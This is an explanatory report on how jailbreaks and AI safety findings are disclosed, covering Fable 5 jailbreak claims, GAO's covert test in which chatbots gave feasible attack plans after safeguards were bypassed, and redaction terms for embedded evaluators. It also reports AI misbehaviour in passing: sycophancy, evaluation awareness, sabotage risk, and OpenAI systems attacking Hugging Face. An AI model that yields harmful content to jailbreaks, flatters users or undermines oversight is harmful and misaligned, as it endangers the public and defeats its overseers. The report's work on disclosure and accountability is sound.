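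A better approach would be to report two ratings, one for the harm a jailbreak could do if attackers had it and one for how likely they are to have it. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its scale, rates a flaw's severity, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System separately estimates the probability that someone will exploit it within 30 days. Resilient Cyber argues that neither is enough alone. If a finder kept a jailbreak secret, only the second rating would fall, and readers could still see that a dangerous technique had not been fixed.

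### Two claims that outsiders couldn't settle

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, also reported a jailbreak that June, separately from Amazon. Shortly after Fable 5's release, he claimed to have got past its safeguards and obtained useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It added that persuading the model to keep talking after a refusal doesn't disable the separate classifiers, and that a wider review of recent use had found no successful bypass that produced dangerous content.

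Either account could be true. A screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text in it, especially when the service can hand a request to Opus 4.8. Only Anthropic has the logs that would show this, and it had just released the model with a promise of unusually strong safeguards. Outsiders could compare the visible answers with textbooks, but they couldn't check the company's review of its own traffic. A neutral examiner with both Pliny's full prompts and the matching logs could probably have determined within a day which model answered.

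Barton-Cooper's claim is hard to check for the opposite reason, because he withheld the details himself. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and included partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. Readers can't judge how severe the jailbreak is without the redacted part, which nobody could safely publish, and SpaceXAI had no obligation to confirm receiving the report. In both cases only the claimant and the company had evidence, so the public had to decide which of them to believe.

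### What the parties could have published

Much of what people were arguing about in June can be described without revealing how the bypass worked.

| Question | What Anthropic or the government told the public | What they could have added safely |
|---|---|---|
| What did the technique produce? | A few vulnerabilities and one demonstration of an exploit | The number found, how many were already public, and how many attempts succeeded |
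| Could other models do the same? | Yes, according to Anthropic, which named the models | The results for each model, from tests run by CAISI or another neutral body |
| How broad was it? | "Narrow", according to Anthropic | How many kinds of task testers tried it on, and on how many it worked |
| Did the repair work? | It blocks over 99% of cases and causes more false positives | The number and variety of attempts, and the false positive rate before and after |
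| Why did the government act? | It feared military use by foreign powers | The standard it applied, and a summary of its own evaluation |

Some of this would help an attacker a little. Attackers who learn that a technique works on many kinds of task have more reason to look for it, so a developer should usually wait for a repair before publishing that fact, as in coordinated disclosure. In this case waiting would have protected very little, because ordinary users had no access to Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July and, if Anthropic was right, other models gave the same help without a bypass. The government may have had classified reasons for saying less, but an attacker could not have learned how to get past a filter from the standard it applied.

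Other testers have published this kind of information. CNAS notes that Fable 5's system card describes how the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and, within days, extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, and it used the same judges for all three models, so readers can compare the models' results.

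CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce each attack, try variants of it, test it on models from across the industry, and decide what the public can safely learn. Had this process existed in June, it could have produced the comparison between models that Anthropic had to supply in its own defence.

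## What researchers, journalists and public watchdogs can test and publish

Most of the people who argued about the Amazon report in June 2026 had access to Fable 5 only as customers. Customers can still learn a good deal about AI models by sending prompts, tallying the answers, and comparing the results with what the companies have promised.

### What an ordinary account is enough for

Many useful tests require no confidential information. In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put ten false claims then spreading online to 11 chatbots. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated such claims more than 28% of the time. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok over 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026),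 nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

Outsiders can also check whether a company's conduct matches its statements. Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson used company websites, technical documents and conversations with the chatbots to compare what the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok say about responsible AI with what they do. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) calls the difference "a striking disconnect".

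Testers can publish nearly all of this work. The main drawback is that developers may train on published questions, which makes repeating the test less informative. A propagandist might learn from the results which chatbot repeats a false claim, but could have learned that by asking the chatbot one question.

Publication becomes harder when someone with an ordinary account finds a way past a safeguard.

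### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a chemistry teacher notices that the hypothetical chatbot's filter misses dangerous requests inside long documents. In coordinated disclosure, the teacher and the company would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The teacher repeats the test and records the date, the model version, the prompts and how often they worked.
2. The teacher sends this to the company privately and proposes a publication date.
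3. The company confirms that it has the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The company repairs the filter while the teacher keeps quiet.
5. The teacher checks the repair.
6. Both publish. They explain what the flaw was and when the company fixed it, but may leave out prompts that could work on other chatbots.

The publication deadline makes the company hurry to fix the flaw. If the company could postpone publication indefinitely, it could also postpone the repair, so whoever found the flaw usually keeps the right to publish once the deadline passes.

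Several of these steps work less well for AI than for ordinary software. A software bug often appears every time someone repeats the same actions, but a chatbot's answers vary, and the developer may change the model between the report and the check. If a flaw appears in 2% of attempts, an engineer who makes 20 attempts has about a 67% chance of never seeing it. The company might then close the report in good faith. A finder can reduce this risk by reporting the number of attempts and the success rate instead of sending one screenshot.

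Step 4 assumes that a repair exists. Developers can often block a particular jailbreak, but they can't remove models' general vulnerability to jailbreaks, so withholding information about that vulnerability for sixty days would protect no one.

People may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. For example, a chatbot might tell students that their wrong answers are right because users like agreement, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. No attacker is involved, and the students could protect themselves if they knew about the problem, so keeping it quiet while the company works on it leaves them worse off.

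The same weakness may also affect several companies' chatbots. If five chatbots have similar filters and the teacher tells only one maker, publishing the weakness after that maker fixes it exposes the other four.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026.

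To count as a security vulnerability, a weakness must be reproducible and meet three conditions. It must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must be able to gain meaningful help from exploiting it, so that it could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term. And a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Ordinary cybersecurity flaws usually qualify, but only a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards do. These include severe weaknesses involving hacking or biology, and universal jailbreaks.

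Most of Transluce's findings about models and their safeguards count as behavioural flaws. Its examples include sycophancy, deception, manipulation, harm to users' mental health, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors. They also include evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to detect that someone is testing it, because this can invalidate test results.

| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
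|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it first | Generally the developer | Transluce decides case by case |
| Longest wait before publication | Generally 60 days after notice, if the system is public | No fixed period |
| Example from the hypothetical chatbot | The filter misses requests inside long documents | The chatbot praises students' wrong answers |

Transluce may wait longer than 60 days if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the vulnerability. It may also tell other companies whose systems might have the same vulnerability.

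When Transluce finds a behavioural flaw, it considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether withholding the finding would help or harm the public. Publishing may help consumers choose safer products without helping malicious people much. By this reasoning, Transluce could report the chatbot's sycophancy at once, because parents can act on the news and it would not help attackers.

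Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition requires a feasible fix, and researchers disagree about how fixable jailbreaks are. Transluce may mean a fix for the particular technique, such as the classifier Anthropic trained in June 2026. But a strict reading would exclude jailbreaks that nobody can yet block, even though those are the most dangerous to publish.

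As an exception, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help people produce chemical weapons or child sexual abuse material. It mentions open-weight models in particular, because developers may be unable to patch them. It may also withhold some of the prompts that triggered the problem. A developer can block the specific prompts it has seen, so the tester needs others to check whether the general problem remains.

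Transluce may also withhold advance notice from a company that has repeatedly retaliated against good-faith testers or that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, a promise not to punish such testers. If a company gives Transluce private access under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement may prevent Transluce from following its usual practice. Testers who have only the public product may therefore be freer to publish than those with private access.

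### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations set by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, helped to develop the standard and has explained how it decides what to leave out. It withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. To identify hazards, it uses a set of requests that models should refuse, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. Developers can point out confidential business information before publication but have no authority to remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

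More than 100 people, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter that cites AEF-1 as an example of terms for evaluators working inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds that such evaluators can't replace wider access for independent researchers.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who hopes to get a job there, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist recorded "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. Bak-Coleman found such cases without special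 access, using published reports, company announcements and personal websites.

### What holds outside testers back

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, but testing a safeguard requires trying to bypass it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that these terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for running tests or publishing the results.

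A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, because both may send the same prompts. But if it closes the chemistry teacher's account after the first report, the teacher can't check whether the problem was fixed. According to Longpre and colleagues, programmes that give chosen researchers better access don't solve this, because they include too few people, offer too little funding and depend on the company's interests.

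In a bug bounty, a company permits testers to look for flaws and pays them for reports, but it may restrict what they can publish. Anthropic's weapons-related programme bans unapproved disclosure, and OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks of GPT-5's biology safeguards required a confidentiality agreement covering prompts, answers and findings.

A finder who signs such an agreement may also give up the deadline that makes coordinated disclosure effective. A narrower agreement could keep the prompts and the model's dangerous answers confidential but let the finder state that a universal jailbreak existed, when the company learned of it, and when the company fixed it.

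### Proposals for a safe harbour and shared reports

In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who do safety research in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts.

The technical part is harder to provide, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Suppose 1,000 accounts send suspicious chemistry prompts in a month, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If the company exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research from suspension, it would have to exempt many of the other 980 too. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. This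 is less of a problem for a legal promise, because the company can decide whether the promise applies after seeing what a person did.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, extended the idea. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it concerns. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarised the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* as a call for researcher protections and better ways to report flaws and coordinate the response.

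Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains that even well-meaning users find it hard to tell developers about a flaw, and harder still to get it fixed. The proposed standard form would ask the chemistry teacher for the model version and the prompts at the start, which would make the flaw easier to reproduce. Through the shared system, the makers of all five chatbots with similar filters would learn of the weakness before anyone published it. The system would need careful protection, however, because an attacker who broke into it would find a collection of unrepaired flaws.

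Supporters of outside testing say that without it, companies are left to judge their own models. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, criticised the way "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". HackerOne, whose staff helped to write the 2025 paper, also backed the proposal, though it has a commercial interest because it runs bug bounties for other companies.

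Companies vary in how far they have adopted the idea. Anthropic's open programme for hacking-related jailbreaks allows publication at an agreed time. Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper says he received only an automated reply to his report to SpaceXAI.

A European standard may make such silence less common. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, ETSI EN 304 223 requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. The standard isn't law, though HackerOne expects it to influence regulators and buyers. But a company could meet the disclosure requirement with a policy that covers ordinary security flaws and includes little about jailbreaks or sycophancy.

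### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

A public watchdog can test a product without asking its maker. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini this way in spring 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine malicious uses of commercial AI. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, is dated 16 October 2026, and the office released it to the public on 18 November.

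GAO chose the four chatbots because they were among the most widely used. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and two to a scenario about damaging the economy by attacking the electrical grid. Investigators used covert accounts that looked like those of ordinary subscribers. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, writes that under the full report's stopping rule, each test would end when the chatbot had given potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it.

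The first prompts, taken from the standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, failed on all four chatbots. This is some evidence that prompts become less effective once published, as Google also found with basic public jailbreaks of Gemini.

Safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but investigators got past them with techniques GAO calls common. All four chatbots eventually gave information that GAO judged feasible, in less than 12 hours. They suggested specific targets and methods, and three also suggested timing. GAO found that the information wasn't new, but the chatbots could combine it into a workable plan in hours instead of weeks or months.

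Investigators then checked the answers by consulting a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, and by visiting some of the places the chatbots had suggested. They built no device and couldn't verify every step. GAO called the information viable if someone could probably act on a plan based on it, which doesn't guarantee that an attack would succeed. Some answers contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one put roads in the wrong place.

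GAO tested each chatbot once, so it could show that these failures were possible but not how common they were. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO's summary doesn't say how often ordinary users would get the same results.

### What GAO left out, and how the companies replied

GAO published the design, the findings and the companies' letters, but not the prompts, the techniques or the technical instructions that the chatbots gave. It labelled the chatbots A to D without revealing which was which. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said GAO omitted the prompts and instructions for safety reasons, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

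Readers lose little by not seeing the instructions, since few could judge them, and publishing them could help an attacker. Customers lose more by not knowing which chatbot did what. But naming the four chatbots wouldn't have allowed a fair ranking, because each faced only one scenario.

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that investigators had used earlier models. SpaceXAI wrote that it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. It also disputed the comparison between models.

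Brinsa reports that OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, or fewer than 1%, fell short of its current policy. As with the 99% block rate of Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, a low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Both OpenAI's and GAO's results can be correct, because OpenAI graded single responses, while GAO judged whether everything a chatbot had told the investigators, taken together, would help an attacker.

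Walsh told FedScoop about a similar discussion with one of the companies, which had sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts by the response they received. About a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected to something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but added that investigators had still obtained what they were after.

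After the tests, one company suspended GAO's covert account and two deleted parts of the conversations. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions came from safeguards or from errors. A suspension or deletion could destroy a private researcher's evidence, so testers of hosted models need to save their own copies of conversations as they go.

### Journalists' tests and a leaked rulebook

Journalists can use the same methods as GAO, and they sometimes obtain documents that a company never meant to publish. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of a Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that contained the company's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules had allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called those passages mistaken, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It declined to release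 the revised rules.

Two weeks later, after Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. Reuters created very little risk by publishing, because the problem was what the rules allowed, and the document contained no method for getting past a safeguard.

In October 2025, NBC News reported that it had used a jailbreak to get instructions for weapons from several OpenAI models. It published the jailbreak's success rate for each model but not the prompt. The open-weight models complied in 243 of 250 attempts and GPT-5-mini in about half, while the main GPT-5 model refused in all 20. These results would be useful to a business choosing a model, but also to an attacker deciding which one to try first. OpenAI could strengthen the models it hosted, but not the copies of the open-weight models that people had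 already downloaded.

Some tests involve no information that needs to be withheld. Bot Mutiny describes one that the *Guardian* reported in October 2026, in which journalists asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did it when asked, Gemini did it after a differently worded request, and Claude refused. The *Guardian* could name every product because anyone could make the same request without a secret technique.

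### Pressure on companies and attention for attackers

Meta's case is the clearest evidence that coverage can change a company's behaviour, because the removal followed Reuters' questions and Meta itself linked the two. GAO's effect is harder to judge because the four companies say they have improved their products, but they release new models every few months anyway. A more definite result so far is political. Mascaro reports that Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate homeland security committee from January 2027, plans one of the first hearings on AI risks.

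Attackers also learn from coverage that trying is worthwhile. Someone who reads about GAO's test learns that testers bypassed the safeguards of four popular chatbots in less than 12 hours, but still has to work out how. People who had never thought of asking a chatbot may now try. Developers' monitoring will catch some of them, but nobody has published evidence on how many people such coverage encourages or how many of them succeed.

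Publicity can also exaggerate findings. Hassan spoke of a terrorist walking away with "a concrete playbook", which is stronger than GAO's definition of a viable plan and leaves out the mistakes investigators found. Exaggeration may push companies to act, but it may also lead them to block more harmless requests.

GAO released its results five to seven months after the tests, well beyond Transluce's usual limit of 60 days. The delay gave the companies time to respond, but the public kept using the products without knowing what GAO had found. Publishing sooner, with the prompts still secret, would have warned users earlier and told attackers little more than that the chatbots could fail.

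GAO's decision not to say which chatbot produced which result also weakened the pressure on the companies. None of the four had to explain a particular failure in public, and most of their replies were general. GAO could still match the chatbots to their results after the companies withdraw the tested models, when the information would help attackers much less.

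## Who checks that an omission is justified

GAO decided for itself what to leave out of its report on chatbots and attack plans, and it had little to gain by hiding a chatbot's failures. A company that edits a report on its own model may have a strong motive to hide them. It might remove a paragraph to protect the public, protect a trade secret or avoid embarrassment, and readers couldn't tell from the gap which reason applied.

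Suppose the hypothetical chatbot company publishes a safety report with one paragraph blacked out "for security reasons". The paragraph may give the filter's threshold of 0.6, which an attacker could use. Or it may describe a month when staff accidentally left the filter off, which customers would want to know about and attackers can no longer exploit. Only someone who has read the paragraph can tell which it is, so any check on omissions depends on who may remove text and on what grounds, who else sees the full version, and who can object.

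### Five redactions in one report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such a check. Anthropic's report assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR read the full text and compared it with the public version. It examined what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether the removals fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

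Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions "intellectual property protection" and the fifth "public safety reasons". METR thought the labels were mostly right, although one of the first four passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that the company could have released part of one passage with little downside.

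In four of these five cases, the gaps in the safety report did not protect the public from dangerous knowledge.

Anthropic left some information out without labeling the omission. It told METR privately that it had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power, and that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic manual check of those tasks. Anthropic also told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, so the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. Readers know about both because METR included them in its review.

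Private information also made METR's review milder. METR dropped one objection and softened others after Anthropic explained things that the report didn't cover. Readers can see these changes but not always the reasons for them.

METR didn't judge whether Anthropic should have put each of these facts in the report. It took the same approach in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR had no redactions to comment on there, but it still based its conclusions partly on evidence the public hadn't seen. Counting a document's redactions is therefore a poor way to estimate how much is missing.

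An evaluator can usually describe what it redacted without revealing it. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, one of its authors, listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato added that none of this had affected the conclusions. The list doesn't help an attacker, and readers can use it to decide whether the missing parts matter to them.

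### Anthropic's terms with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require some redactions. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

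METR had previously worked under terms that gave Anthropic more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments but did not change their conclusions.

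Anthropic had given up its veto by the next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

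The level of access probably explains more of this difference than the terms do. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on a single internal report. The later reviewers saw a great deal of other private data, so Anthropic had more to protect. Two reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that as evaluators see more private data, their conclusions become better informed and harder for readers to check.

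According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a security reason and a commercial one. If fast AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic believes, helping rivals go faster puts the public at risk, and it would also reduce Anthropic's lead. The company gave a similar mix of reasons for Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development. A reader who accepts that both motives are real may still not know whether Anthropic would have removed a particular passage for safety alone.

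METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. This makes the redactions a greater obstacle to outside review. Readers could rely on METR to read a single test score correctly, but other experts might reach a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence if they could see it.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should avoid putting readers in this position. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. She accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

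Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Developers could learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy them, which they rarely can now. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate over safety standards. And readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. She doesn't expect perfection, since her own team published its methods but not its prompts or code. She was also writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where evidence is more often withheld because it is a trade secret than because it would help someone get past a filter.

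### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

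METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. At that rate, a year's worth of research takes about 185 days, compared with about 182.5 at a speedup of exactly two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

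Nobody could use the missing words to get past a safeguard, and "roughly two" would probably not have helped a competitor much more than "not yet by a factor of 2". The arrangement worked in this case because METR had read both versions and was free to publish the difference, though readers had to wait until November.

Without an evaluator who has seen the company's private evidence, readers have to assume good faith. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the same August report for revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he called it a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An evaluator with access to the private evidence can test part of that presumption.

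### OpenAI's terms with four assessors

OpenAI made its own agreements a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is harder to justify when assessors find that one of the company's tests was badly designed than when they find a weakness that attackers could exploit.

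Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the agreement.

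*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the other terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The ban on removing a finding just because it is unfavourable directly addresses omissions made to avoid embarrassment, but it will be hard to enforce because most unfavourable facts inside a company are also confidential. If an assessor found the log from the month the hypothetical chatbot's filter was off, the company could truthfully call the log confidential and ask for its removal. The assessor could then tell readers that a redaction had weakened the evidence, but might not be able to tell them what the evidence was.

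Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's mistake or a misunderstood remark. It also lets OpenAI decide whether readers hear about a problem when the only evidence is what an employee said.

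Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by Transluce staff, starting in early December, of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish results about such models, however harmless the details are. If the staff found that a test works on a released model but fails on an internal one, Transluce could publish only the first result.

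Transluce has more ways to object than Apollo has described. It can take a disagreement over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will be able to compare them with the redacted version. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and the public has to trust it to object when it should.

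OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The other two assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, but its agreement seems designed more to improve OpenAI's models than to check the company's claims.

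| Arrangement | What the company can remove | Who sees the full findings | What the evaluator can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, older terms | Anything, including the whole review | METR and Anthropic | Disclose the terms and whether Anthropic used them |
| Anthropic and METR, November assessment | Any non-public information | METR and Anthropic | Disclose that redactions exist and whether the findings depend on them |
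| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo and OpenAI | Explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Transluce, OpenAI and the board committee | Appeal to executives and the committee, and disclose restrictions that affected the conclusions |

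Under the terms these evaluators have published, neither they nor anyone else outside the two companies can overrule a redaction. But the evaluators have gained the right to tell readers that something is missing. A report that repeatedly notes missing evidence looks bad, so this right puts some pressure on a company, but only if readers notice and care.

### Evaluators who need an invitation

Even if an AI company can't veto a reviewer's report, it can still choose who writes the next one. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff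 and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's reports have since been fairly critical. METR published Anthropic's private estimate of its own speedup and disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. Still, the terms don't remove the objection that the evaluators' authority can be revoked. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks have no power to remove those supervisors.

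OpenAI's programme shows how much outside scrutiny depends on the company's goodwill. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

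These limits affect omissions too, because an assessor can't object that something is missing if nobody mentioned it. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots."

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's and describes the pilot as a first step. A fuller assessment is planned for early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it didn't meet Altman's promise.

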